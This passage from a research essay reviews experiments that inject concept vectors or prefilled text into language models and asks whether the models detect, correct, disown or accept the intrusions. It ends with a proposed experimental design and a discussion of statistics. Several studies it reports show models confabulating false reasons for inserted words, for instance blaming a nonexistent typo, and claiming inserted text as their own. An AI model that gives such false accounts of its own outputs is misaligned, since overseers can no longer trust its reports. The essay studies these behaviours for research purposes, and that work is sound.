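A model can also contain signs of an injection that don't show in its reply. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation and removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then used the logit lens, which converts activations at earlier layers into token probabilities the way the model normally does after its last layer. Under some prompts, an injection brought the probability of "yes" close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but the probability dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar rise and fall in Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B when the models denied an injection.

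Changing the prompt can bring some of this signal into the answer. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, with 0.8% false alarms. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. The Qwen model reached its highest accuracy, 84%, when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. Nobody has a good explanation for these differences, but they mean that a low detection rate under one prompt is weak evidence of what the model could report under another.

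The hidden signal also carries information about which concept was injected. Given a numbered list of nine concepts, the model's late layers identified the injected one well above chance, with 99.9% for "programming" and 89% for "death", though never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the choices carried up to 1.66 bits of information, about as much as reliably telling apart three equally likely concepts. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the detector uses them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

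### Training a model to detect injections

Detection improves quickly with training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers trained a single extra vector that was always present in Gemma, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This raised detection of untrained concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms, so most of the detection mechanism must already have been in place.

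In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning. It named 71.2% of the concepts and raised no false alarms.

The trained detector is narrower than a general sense that something is odd. In Gemma 2 9B, it did not respond to 94% of random vectors of the same length. It also missed nearly all concept vectors made with methods that produced quite different directions from those in training. Between the injection layer and the last layer, vectors for different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction, which the model uses to report an injection. A trained detector can work differently from an untrained model's, so its success doesn't show how Opus 4.1 or an ordinary Gemma detects an injected concept.

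Training models to detect an injection didn't make them less susceptible to it. Rivera and Africa injected vectors for wrong answers to factual questions, and all five models they tested gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The training had also damaged Gemma's general abilities, but the result shows that a model can reliably report an injection and still give the answer it promotes.

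### A detector like a smoke alarm

Lederman and Mahowald compare their findings with an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In their reading, people notice that something unusual has happened in their thinking and then make up a plausible story about what it was. The model's answer "apple" would likewise be a made-up story, or confabulation.

The conflict account is the closest match among theories of speech monitoring. In this account, a monitor gives a warning without any information about which word was intended. The gates in Gemma work similarly, combining many small signs of trouble into one answer. People with aphasia who reject a word without finding the right one also detect a problem without identifying it, but they are missing the word they intended, whereas the model fails to name the injected concept.

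A conflict monitor should miss the strongest intrusions, because they outweigh the alternatives by so much that there is little conflict to detect. A detector like Gemma's should instead miss the weakest, because Gemma's evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger, and detection improves until the text starts to break down.

The tasks differ too. A speaker who nearly says "dog" is trying to say "cat", and nobody has warned them that they might slip. In the injected-thought test, the model reads in the prompt that a thought may be injected, and the expected answer is "no". The injected concept isn't competing with another concept in the answer, so we can't tell from these detection rates whether a model about to write "cat" would notice "dog" less often than "table".

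## How a model corrects, disowns or defends what it has written

When Lindsey injected the concept "amphitheaters" into a late layer of Claude Opus 4.1, the model wrote that its mental state felt "like my typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd", and took back its earlier denial that a thought had been injected. The model noticed the error but didn't fully repair it, because it never supplied the word that belonged after "typical".

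Lindsey counted replies like this one as failures, because the model had already written the concept. They occurred especially with injection at late layers, which leaves few layers in which the model could detect the disturbance before it writes the word. But once written, the word becomes ordinary input and passes through every layer, giving the model a second chance to notice it. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model used that chance, because the vector was still present when it wrote "wait".

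### Restarts in steered answers

To study corrections of this kind, McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and injected a randomly chosen topic during the answer. They excluded topics that normally come up in answers to the question, so that the injected topic was unrelated to it. A judge model divided each answer into attempts, counting a new attempt only where the answering model explicitly began again. It scored each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the question and avoided the injected topic.

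Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of all answers, its last attempt also scored higher than its first, which counts here as a recovery. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 answers, so the injection or the text it produced caused the restarts. Recovery was often incomplete. In the answer about body positions, the score rose from 0 to 75, but the new explanation of probability still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

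The 3.8% leaves out answers that drifted back to the question without announcing it. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for these silent recoveries, but its scores were too high. Answers that it gave 8 or more out of 10 averaged only 3.3 when a person rated them. So nobody knows how often the smaller models recovered silently.

McKenzie and colleagues also tried ten injection strengths, applying each one to every topic. Llama restarted most often, in 2.7% of answers, slightly below the strength they had calibrated for the main experiment. Its restarts succeeded most often, 83% of the time, when the injection was a little weaker still. The restart rate is lower than 7.4% because a strength that suits one topic is too weak or too strong for another. There is little to correct when the injection is weak, and a strong injection makes the text too repetitive for a coherent correction.

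When the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model may have checked its text more closely, as Levelt's attentive speakers do, or the instruction may simply have made phrases like "wait" more likely. The researchers also trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that go off topic and then recover. It restarted more often after this training, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same, so it evidently learned to announce corrections without getting better at making them.

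The restarts depend partly on identifiable activity inside the model. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents whose activity differs depending on whether an answer matches its question or belongs to another one. Switching off these latents reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random latents did not reduce it. Roughly half of the 26 are more active when the answer is on topic, so the group isn't simply a detector of off-topic text.

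### The same text without the injection

A prefill is text that an experimenter places at the start of a model's reply as though the model had written it. McKenzie and colleagues used prefills to test whether Llama has to detect the disturbance itself to correct its answer. They gave the model the openings of steered, off-topic answers and let it continue freely with no vector present.

| Condition | Answers | Began again | Restarts that improved the answer |
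|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, no prefill | not given | 2–3% | about 50% |

The unsteered model had no disturbance to detect, so reading off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart. This resembles the part of Levelt's perceptual loop that checks spoken words. The result doesn't prove that the steered model also relied only on its text, since a restart could have more than one cause.

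The injection may make the off-topic words harder for the model to notice. While the vector for body positions is present, "standing" and "sitting" are more probable continuations, so they may seem less out of place when the model reads them back. The vector also pushes each new attempt off topic, which would explain why only about half of the steered restarts succeed.

The comparison exaggerates how much the injection suppresses restarts. To get long off-topic passages, the researchers had to choose prompts on which the steered model hadn't corrected itself early, which lowered its restart rate to 2–3%, compared with 7.4% in the main experiment. The unsteered model restarted at about that 7.4% rate with the shortest prefill and at less than twice that rate with the others. The difference in success is more reliable, because about half of the steered model's restarts improved the answer in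 the main experiment as well. Multiplying the restart rate by the success rate gives a recovery rate of about 7–13% of answers for the unsteered model and 3.8% for the steered one.

### Staying on topic after a restart

After a restart, the vector is still present at every token, yet some answers stay on topic, possibly because a few on-topic sentences make further ones more likely. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recoveries. Steered text scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no on-topic passage before it, and 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage written without steering. The text that the model wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5. The on-topic passage was as long as that text, so its length can't explain the difference between 30.4 and 54.5.

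On-topic context therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The rest may occur because the words of the correction provide a stronger context than a neutral passage, or because the act of correcting engages processes that counteract the vector. Adding a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake" before the neutral passage would help distinguish these explanations.

Selection could also explain part of the gap. The corrected texts came from answers that had already improved, while the continuations in the other two conditions weren't selected this way. The experiment gives some reason to think that a correction has a lasting effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

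### Errors in the model's own reply

Even without steering, Llama carried on with the off-topic text in at least 86% of cases. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, offers a partial explanation. He gave 14 models the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained it, for example the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui placed it in the model's own reply and let the model continue. He then calculated a "blind spot":

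blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that level, a model that reached the right answer after 80% of the user's errors would reach it after only 28% of the errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were usually able to correct the error but didn't do so without that cue.

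Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". Two other large collections were generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The typical example contained 30 correction words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors, the blind spot shrank by 76%.

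Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that people also detect more errors in other people's speech than in their own. But Tsui's two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as whose it is. The model has to write a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but it can stop after "The answer is 3" in its own reply unless "Wait" is added. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of these two differences. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from a tendency to end the reply rather than a failure to notice the error.

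The errors in these experiments were whole statements or topics. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, came closer to a slip of the tongue by changing single words. As 19 open models answered simple factual questions, he replaced every "the" in their replies with a fixed random word such as "canoe" or "scarf", and the models continued from the altered text. One model, asked about the capital of Australia, blended the inserted word with its answer and then corrected itself: "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra."

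Most replies went worse than this. Depending on the model, 62–97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. The model remarked on the word in 1–46% of replies and still gave the correct answer in 12–48%. (A reply could fall into several of these categories.) The swaps should have been easy to notice, because a noun in place of "the" breaks the sentence's grammar, which human word substitutions rarely do. But the swap recurred at every later "the", including those in attempted corrections, and this probably caused many of the breakdowns.

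After a swap, all 19 models became less certain of their next tokens. Cetoli takes this as a sign that they registered the change internally, but it is weak evidence of monitoring, because damaged text is harder to predict whoever wrote it. Models whose uncertainty rose more also didn't comment on the swaps more often. Mistral-Small-24B had the second-largest rise but commented on only 3% of swaps, while Qwen2.5-14B had less than half that rise and commented on 46%.

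### Disowning a word or accepting it

If a model judges its words only by whether they fit the text, changing its earlier internal activity should not affect whether it accepts them. To test this, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically answered that the word was an accident.

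In other trials, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intentional more often. Vectors for other concepts did not have a similar effect, and neither did injecting the "bread" vector after the prefill, while the model was being asked whether it had meant the word. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its activity before the word appeared.

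Lindsey suggests that the injection makes the model treat "bread" as a word it had planned to say. The injection could instead act like a hidden mention of bread in the sentence, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer even if the model had no record of a plan. Both explanations fit the results. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the model, whereas detection of injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

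Speakers who said "grön" but heard their own recorded voice say "grå" usually accepted the word as theirs too. But Lind and colleagues changed only what the speakers heard afterwards, while Lindsey also changed the model's earlier activity to match the prefilled word. The closer parallel is a prefill without an injection, and the model typically disowned those words. However, "grå" was a possible answer to the speakers' task, whereas Lindsey's random words weren't plausible answers to the model's.

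Models accept most inserted text when it is a plausible answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to make harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text favouring the other option. When asked whether it had written everything attributed to it, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never disowned text it had written. With prompts designed to encourage detection, it disowned 95% of inserted reasoning, so the lower figures don't show the limit of its ability.

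Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model kept to or moved away from the inserted opinion. Opus 4.5 often did only one of the two things expected of a model that recognised that the text wasn't its own.

| Where the researchers inserted the text | Disowned it but kept to its opinion | Accepted it as its own but moved away from its opinion |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's reasoning | 11% | 25% |
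| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar style mainly made models disown the text, while an opinion they didn't usually hold mainly made them move away from that opinion. Across models, the rates of disowning and moving away were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Speakers, too, may notice a slip without correcting it. The right-hand column is stranger, because the model returned to its usual answer while still claiming the text that contradicted it. It may have treated the text as a view it had reconsidered, which wouldn't require it to notice anything foreign.

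### Invented reasons

When a model accepts a word that someone else supplied, it often adds an explanation. In Lindsey's "bread" example, the model claimed that it had meant the word, invented a reason for thinking of it, and then backed away from that reason as bizarre. Lindsey didn't count replies like this as disowning the word, so his measure of acceptance includes some hesitant replies. In another example, the invented reason was plausible enough that the model stated it confidently.

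Cetoli collected several confabulations of this kind. One model explained "rowboat" with "I meant to say 'That's all!'" and apologised. Gemma 3 27B claimed that it had used "scarf" to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B blamed "doormat" on a typing error in the user's question, which contained none. Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had changed into another, and at least one of those said the change was in the question.

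These accounts are false, but most aren't unreasonable. A model's reply normally contains only its own words, and nobody had told these models that someone might alter them, so a slip or a joke was a more likely cause of a stray "rowboat" than a hidden experimenter. Some of Lind and colleagues' participants likewise corrected themselves for a wrong colour they had never said. Both the models and the participants seem to have based their explanations on what usually causes such errors, without access to the real cause.

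Models are also more likely to keep a whole answer when it appears to be their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that could see its original answer tended to stick to it. This bias was much smaller when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model. An injected concept that has entered a reply may persist because of the same bias, since the model treats it as something it has already said.

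### Intended topics

A model can correct an answer by comparing it with a plan only if it has a plan. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for one by collecting 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The model's answers were about far fewer topics after it was trained as an assistant than before.

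A model could give a narrow range of answers without choosing a topic before it begins to write, so the researchers made it start on a topic of their choosing, with a prefill such as "Haggis is". They then measured the entropy of its later predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. In all eight domains, entropy was higher when the prefill followed an open request than when it followed a request to describe the prefilled topic, such as haggis. The untrained model showed the opposite pattern, so the amount of information in the request can't fully explain the effect. The result fits the idea that the trained model had already chosen a different topic, which conflicted with the prefill.

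Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether the beginning of its answer was a prefill. A transformer stores results for every earlier token, and its attention heads use these results when it writes later tokens. After the model had answered the open request, the researchers replaced the stored results for that request with those for "Describe haggis". If the model had freely chosen pizza, for example, its answer no longer matched the stored request, and it wrongly reported a prefill. The researchers could produce such false reports in all eight domains, though the timing of the replacement mattered in some.

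Conversely, when the answer really did begin with a prefill about haggis, the same replacement made the model accept it. Across five domains, the probability that the model would report the prefill started between 56% and 99%. The replacement lowered it to below 1% in four domains and to 16% in the fifth. The replacement worked even just before the model gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison when asked. The comparison didn't rely on the internal surprise signal that affects the entropy of the model's predictions, so a model can become less certain after a prefill without using that uncertainty to report the prefill.

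This experiment is less direct evidence of intention than it may seem. In the trials with a replacement, the request named haggis, so the model may have compared its answer with what the user now seemed to have asked for, rather than with a plan of its own. The trials without a replacement are better evidence, because the request named no food, yet the model usually disowned "Haggis is" and accepted its own choice. It must have used some information about what it would have chosen, although it could have worked this out afresh when asked.

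Poems provide evidence of more specific plans. The earlier experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that changing a planned rhyme at the line break could change the rest of the next line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found the same in open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, where changing the planned rhyme altered the words leading up to it more than random sampling did. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, it had no more effect than sampling. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that the main influence on the next line's rhyme shifts from the last word of the first line to the line break. That experiment studied families of rhyming words, so the plan it located may specify a sound but not a particular word.

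### Whether a model can slip without an intended word

One could object that a model can't make a slip of the tongue, because it never meant to say anything. On this view, "dog" in place of "cat" is just a less probable output, and comparing it with a speech error is a mistake.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Developers train chatbots to produce text that people rate highly, which may not favour expressing any particular thought. An intention also usually commits a person to an outcome and limits what they consider afterwards, but a system that always picks the highest-rated continuation may have no such commitment. Many philosophers, following Paul Grice, also hold that a speaker with a communicative intention must aim to change the listener's mind by getting the listener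 to recognise that aim.

A slip requires much less than an intention to change someone's mind. Someone alone in a room who looks at a cat and says "dog" has made one. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots' sentences can have meaning without such intentions, and add that people's words can also differ from what they had in mind. The comparison with models requires only that something settles the target before the wrong word appears, and that the system can use that target to notice or repair the error.

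By that standard, the objection is too strong. The trained models behave as though they have settled on a topic before they write about it, and a planned rhyme can shape the words before it. The model's verdict on "bread" also depends on earlier activity. None of this shows that a model has an intended word for every position in a sentence. When it answers a question with a single word, its plan may be no more than the high probability of the target word. Substituting another word is still a departure from the target, but it resembles a human slip less than straying from a chosen topic does.

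Speakers may not have a complete plan either. Lind and colleagues argue that people often work out exactly what they mean as they speak, partly by listening to themselves. They draw on the linguist Per Linell, who thought speakers usually start without knowing precisely what they will say. Their own experiment gives this limited support, because participants were naming colours and the right word was never in doubt. Still, a definition of a slip that requires a complete intention before every word might exclude some ordinary human slips as well as those of models.

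The objection has more force when the injection also changes the plan. McKenzie and colleagues injected only while Llama was writing its answer, so the results it had stored for the question were unaffected, and Llama could use them to detect that the answer had gone off topic. If they had injected the same topic during the question as well, Lindsey's "bread" result suggests that Llama would have restarted less often and more often defended the injected topic as what it meant to write. Such an answer would look more like a change of mind than a slip. This probably wouldn't happen every time, because Lindsey's "amphitheaters" injection covered the question about injected thoughts, and the model still stopped.

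## Whether models miss related substitutions more often

As of December 2026, no published injection experiment seems to have compared how often models notice concepts closely related to their answer with how often they notice distantly related ones. Gangloff injected broader concepts while a model wrote about narrower ones, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced Texas with California. Both experiments measured whether the related concept changed the text, but not whether the model noticed it.

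### Why the existing designs leave a gap

To exclude related topics, McKenzie and colleagues recorded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answers to each question and never used them as intruders. They also dropped latents with relatively abstract labels, because models have trouble recognising an abstract intrusion as abnormal. Both filters favour intruders that are easy to notice, so the recovery rate of 3.8% may be too high for intruders in general.

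The judge model would also need a new prompt. In the existing prompt, the injected topic is called an "unrelated feature", and the judge scores how well the answer resists it. If the topic were related, a good answer might mention it and lose points.

In a smaller run, the researchers made vectors from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles instead of latents. Llama recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers, or about ten. Random articles are rarely related to a question such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and ten recoveries are too few to split into related and unrelated cases.

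The injected-thought test has a different problem because it has no competing correct answer to compare with the injected concept. Lindsey asked whether the model detected a thought, and it isn't meaningful to rate how close "bread" is to "no". Lederman and Mahowald could compare the injected concept only with the model's wrong guesses.

Zou and colleagues' task would be easier to adapt. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens in a list and asked the model for its position. An experimenter could inject "dog" at the token "cat" in some trials and at "table" in others. The task needs no judge model and already has useful controls. Models located random vectors of the same length less often than chance, and they rarely picked the right position when the researchers wrote the concept word there instead of injecting the concept. The adapted task would show whether models find a related concept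 harder to detect in their own activity, but not whether they would miss it in an answer.

### Rival predictions

A monitor that reads finished text should miss related substitutions more often when they make plausible answers. "The capital of France is Rome" has a city where a city belongs, while "The capital of France is banana" looks wrong even to a reader who hasn't checked the facts. The monitor should miss the same errors whether an injection or a prefill caused them.

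A detector of unusual activity, like the one *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes in Gemma, is less likely to respond differently to related and unrelated concepts, because vectors of equal length disturb the model's activity by the same amount. The related concept should be harder to detect only if part of its vector points in a direction the model's activity already takes when it is about to give the right answer.

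Suppose the cosine between the vector for "Rome" and the direction expected for "Paris" is 0.6. The part of the "Rome" vector at right angles to that direction has √(1 − 0.6²), or 0.8, of the vector's full length. A detector that responded only to this part would treat the injection as 20% weaker.

The strength needed for takeover can outweigh this difference. In the earlier invented example, "banana" took over at a strength of 4, while "Rome" took over at 2.7 or 8, depending on how much its vector also helped "Paris". If the two vectors are equally long, the unusual part of the Rome injection is 0.8 × 2.7, or about 2.2, at the lower strength and 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, at the higher one. The detector would be more likely to miss "Rome" than "banana" if "Rome" took over at 2.7, and more likely to catch it if "Rome" took over at 8.

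A conflict monitor could catch related intruders more often than unrelated ones, because a related intruder's vector also supports the target and keeps it close behind. Whether an experiment reveals this depends on how the experimenter matches the two kinds of intruder. Suppose both kinds take over 50% of answers on average, but related intruders take over about half the runs of every question, while unrelated ones take over 97% of runs on half the questions and 3% on the others. Nearly all the unrelated takeovers then occur on questions where the intruder leads by about 3.5 logits, which leaves little conflict to detect, while the related takeovers all come from near ties. This could realistically happen, because the takeover condition suggests that unrelated concepts take over more abruptly.

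### Swapped names and inserted sentences

Text-only experiments can test the prediction about finished text. The simplest use versions of the Moses question, in which people overlook a wrong but related name. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested models with questions such as which artist designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid", although the church is in Barcelona. A late version of GPT-3, davinci-003, missed the error in 72% of these questions.

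In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna questions containing a wrong word that was either closer to the right one or further from it. The questions described Snoopy, the cartoon dog, as a cat or as a mouse, and the researchers told the models to report any error. ChatGPT tended to miss the error when the wrong word was close to the right one, as people do, but Vicuna did not.

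These models are long out of date. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the Moses illusion as something that happened to early or smaller models. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), researchers have not widely explored such illusions in language models. The paper counts an error as a semantic illusion only if the model can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly, which rules out errors caused by not knowing the answer. A new test would also need new questions, because current models' training data probably mentions Moses and the ark many times.

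The closest recent evidence comes from the chains of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the chains and asked four open models whether anyone had changed them. One edit inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest into the reasoning on an exam question. When told that their reasoning contained an inserted step, the models found this sentence in 42.5–89.5% of cases on one set of questions. They found paraphrased or deleted steps in only a few per cent of cases.

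The researchers then replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step. The models' accuracy at judging whether a chain had been changed fell below 50% on every set of questions. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%, so the models either flagged untouched chains more often than edited ones or sometimes gave no usable verdict. This is good evidence that relevant insertions are harder to notice. However, a language model wrote the relevant sentences for each problem, so their style, as well as their topic, may have made them harder to notice.

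A related effect appears in models' probabilities. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested models on Dutch texts with words such as "again" and "too", which make sense only if something similar came before. "Again an apple", for example, needs an earlier apple in the right role. When the text was incoherent, models gave the word a higher probability if a distractor elsewhere in the text matched it. The probability was still lower than in a coherent text, so a monitor that looked for improbable words would still get a warning, but a weaker one.

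Models also miss inserted text more often when it agrees with their own views. Wang and colleagues compared insertions that argued for the model's usual choice with insertions that argued against it. Of the four models that detected insertions better than chance, three disowned the opposing text significantly more often, with odds 1.7 to 3.7 times as high. If a model disowned 10% of the agreeing insertions, odds 3.7 times as high would mean that it disowned 29% of the opposing ones. Both kinds of insertion were about the same choice, so this effect doesn't depend on closeness in topic.

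The evidence on models' own errors includes no remote errors for comparison. In Tsui's simplest questions, the wrong answers were off by one or reversed, such as 3 for 1 + 1. None were as remote as 700, so we can't tell whether closeness contributed to the blind spot. Tsui also tested natural errors that models had left uncorrected. When he presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Natural errors probably resemble the truth more than planted ones do, but some come from a lack of knowledge, which no monitor could make up for.

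### A direct test

In most of these experiments, the related error was also the more plausible one. An experimenter can separate relatedness from plausibility by putting the answer in the prompt: "There is a cat in the box. What is in the box? Describe it in a paragraph." A box can hold a dog as easily as a chair, but only "dog" is related to "cat". The answer is easy to check, and asking for a paragraph gives the model a chance to correct itself. The experimenter would keep only questions that the model always answers correctly without an injection. Questions about capitals or other facts would be a useful second set, although related answers are more plausible there.

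Each concept should serve as both a related and an unrelated intruder:

| Object in the box | "Dog" injected | "Chair" injected |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Related | Unrelated |
| Table | Unrelated | Related |

This arrangement matters because Gemma's detection rate ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the concept. If "dog" is easy to detect, it raises the rate equally in both conditions.

The test also needs many such sets of words, because a single inserted word or phrase can have unusual effects. Besides 100 ordinary words, Cetoli inserted the phrase "Mandela effect", the name for a false memory that many people share. Qwen2.5-14B commented on this phrase in 78% of replies, compared with 46% overall. Qwen2.5-72B commented on it in 10%, compared with 45% overall.

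Related words should not resemble each other in sound or spelling, because that resemblance alone may cause a substitution to be missed. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes questions about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept these questions, even though the jazz musician and the astronaut have little in common besides a surname.

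For each question, the experimenter would find the strength at which each intruder takes over in about half of the runs. If the takeover rates matched only on average, the two intruders could still differ in conflict on individual questions. The experimenter should also run both intruders at equal strength, because matching their takeover rates may require different strengths, and an activity detector picks up a stronger injection more easily.

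Every takeover supplies its own control. The experimenter cuts the answer off just after "There is a dog in the box", prefills that text, and lets the model continue without the vector. In another condition, the vector for "dog" is present but the prefill contains the right answer, "cat". The three kinds of monitor should behave differently:

| Condition | Monitor that reads text | Detector of unusual activity | Conflict monitor |
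|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word, no vector | Misses related words more often | Gives no warning | Gives no warning |
| Right word, vector present | Gives no warning | Misses related concepts more often only if they disturb the expected activity less | Warns more often about related concepts |
| Wrong word, vector present | Misses related words more often | Same as in the row above | Catches related words more often if the target stays close behind |

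The prefills must look exactly like ordinary replies. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the inserted messages accidentally contained hidden formatting tags. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to who had written the text, and its verdicts changed substantially after the researchers removed the tags.

Spontaneous repairs and answers to a direct question need separate scores. When Napa and colleagues didn't warn the models about possible edits, the models did no better than chance, so a model that makes no repair may still answer correctly when asked. The experimenter would let the model finish one copy of the conversation and record any repair. In a second copy, they would remove the vector after the wrong word and ask the model whether anything had interfered with its activity.

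The false-alarm rate for this question should come from runs in which the model reads the same wrong text without an injection. Otherwise a model could score well just by noticing that "dog" is wrong. Some runs should also include an unrelated question whose correct answer is no, because Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can push a small model towards "yes" whatever the question.

### Errors that the count leaves out

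An experiment that counts repairs only after takeovers misses the cases where the model stopped the injected concept before writing it. Suppose that, without this early stopping, related and unrelated concepts would each have taken over 100 answers. The model stops 20 related and 60 unrelated takeovers early, then repairs 10% of the rest, which is 8 of 80 related and 4 of 40 unrelated. The repair rates are equal, but the model has stopped or repaired only 28 related takeovers, compared with 64 unrelated ones.

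Matching the takeover rates makes this problem worse, because the experimenter unknowingly compensates for the early stops by injecting the unrelated concepts more strongly, so the runs at equal strength are essential. The experimenter should also ask the direct question after answers that kept the target, and report repairs as a share of both takeovers and all injected answers.

The judge can introduce another bias, similar to the one that affects collectors of slips. It will detect a takeover that the model repairs, because the answer contains something like "wait", but it may score an unrepaired related takeover, such as "dog", as a good answer. Suppose the model repairs 38 of 1,000 unrelated takeovers (3.8%) and 19 of 1,000 related ones (1.9%). If the judge misses half of the 981 unrepaired related takeovers, the repair rate for related takeovers will appear to be 19 out of about 510,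 or 3.7%, nearly the same as the rate for unrelated ones.

Some judge models miss related errors more often than unrelated ones. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judge models the correct answer to each question and asked them to grade right and wrong answers. For a question about a goalkeeper, the right answer was Gianluigi Buffon, and the wrong one was either plausible, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or the name of a random person. On science questions, Qwen-2.5-72B graded 92.7% of answers correctly when the wrong ones were random and 84.7% when they were plausible. Half of all the answers were right, so if the model graded those equally well both times, it accepted 16 percentage points more of the plausible wrong answers than of the random ones. Qwen's gap was smaller on two other sets of questions and reversed on a third. GPT-5 was at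 least as accurate with plausible wrong answers as with random ones on all four sets.

For the box questions, a program can check most answers by searching for "cat" and "dog". Some answers will describe an animal that barks without naming it, and these still need a judge. The experimenter should first test the judge on answers with related errors deliberately added.

### Hit rates, false alarms and sample size

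A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a model that says yes to everything detects every injection. The usual measure that combines them is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(2%) is −2.05. A d′ of 0 means that the model reports an injection equally often whether or not one occurred.

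| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 1.21 |
| 50% | 2% | 2.05 |
| 50% | 11% | 1.23 |

If a model detects 20% of related and 50% of unrelated injections, with 2% false alarms for both, it is better at detecting the unrelated ones. But an unrelated wrong text, such as one about a chair, may cause more false alarms than a related one, such as one about a dog. If the false-alarm rate for unrelated text were 11%, the model would be about equally good at detecting both.

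The informative document that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt greatly improved Qwen's detection as measured by d′. With the default prompt, Qwen had a hit rate of 0.3% and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, which gives a d′ of 0.13. With the document, the hit rate was 39.9% and the false alarm rate was 0.8%, which gives a d′ of 2.15.

When a model raises no false alarms, its estimated d′ depends heavily on the number of control trials. If it raises none in 100 trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be 3% or 0.1%. With a hit rate of 20%, d′ would be 1.04 if the false-alarm rate were 3% and 2.25 if it were 0.1%, so comparing d′ values requires many more than 100 control trials.

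Repairs are rare, so they require the largest samples. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

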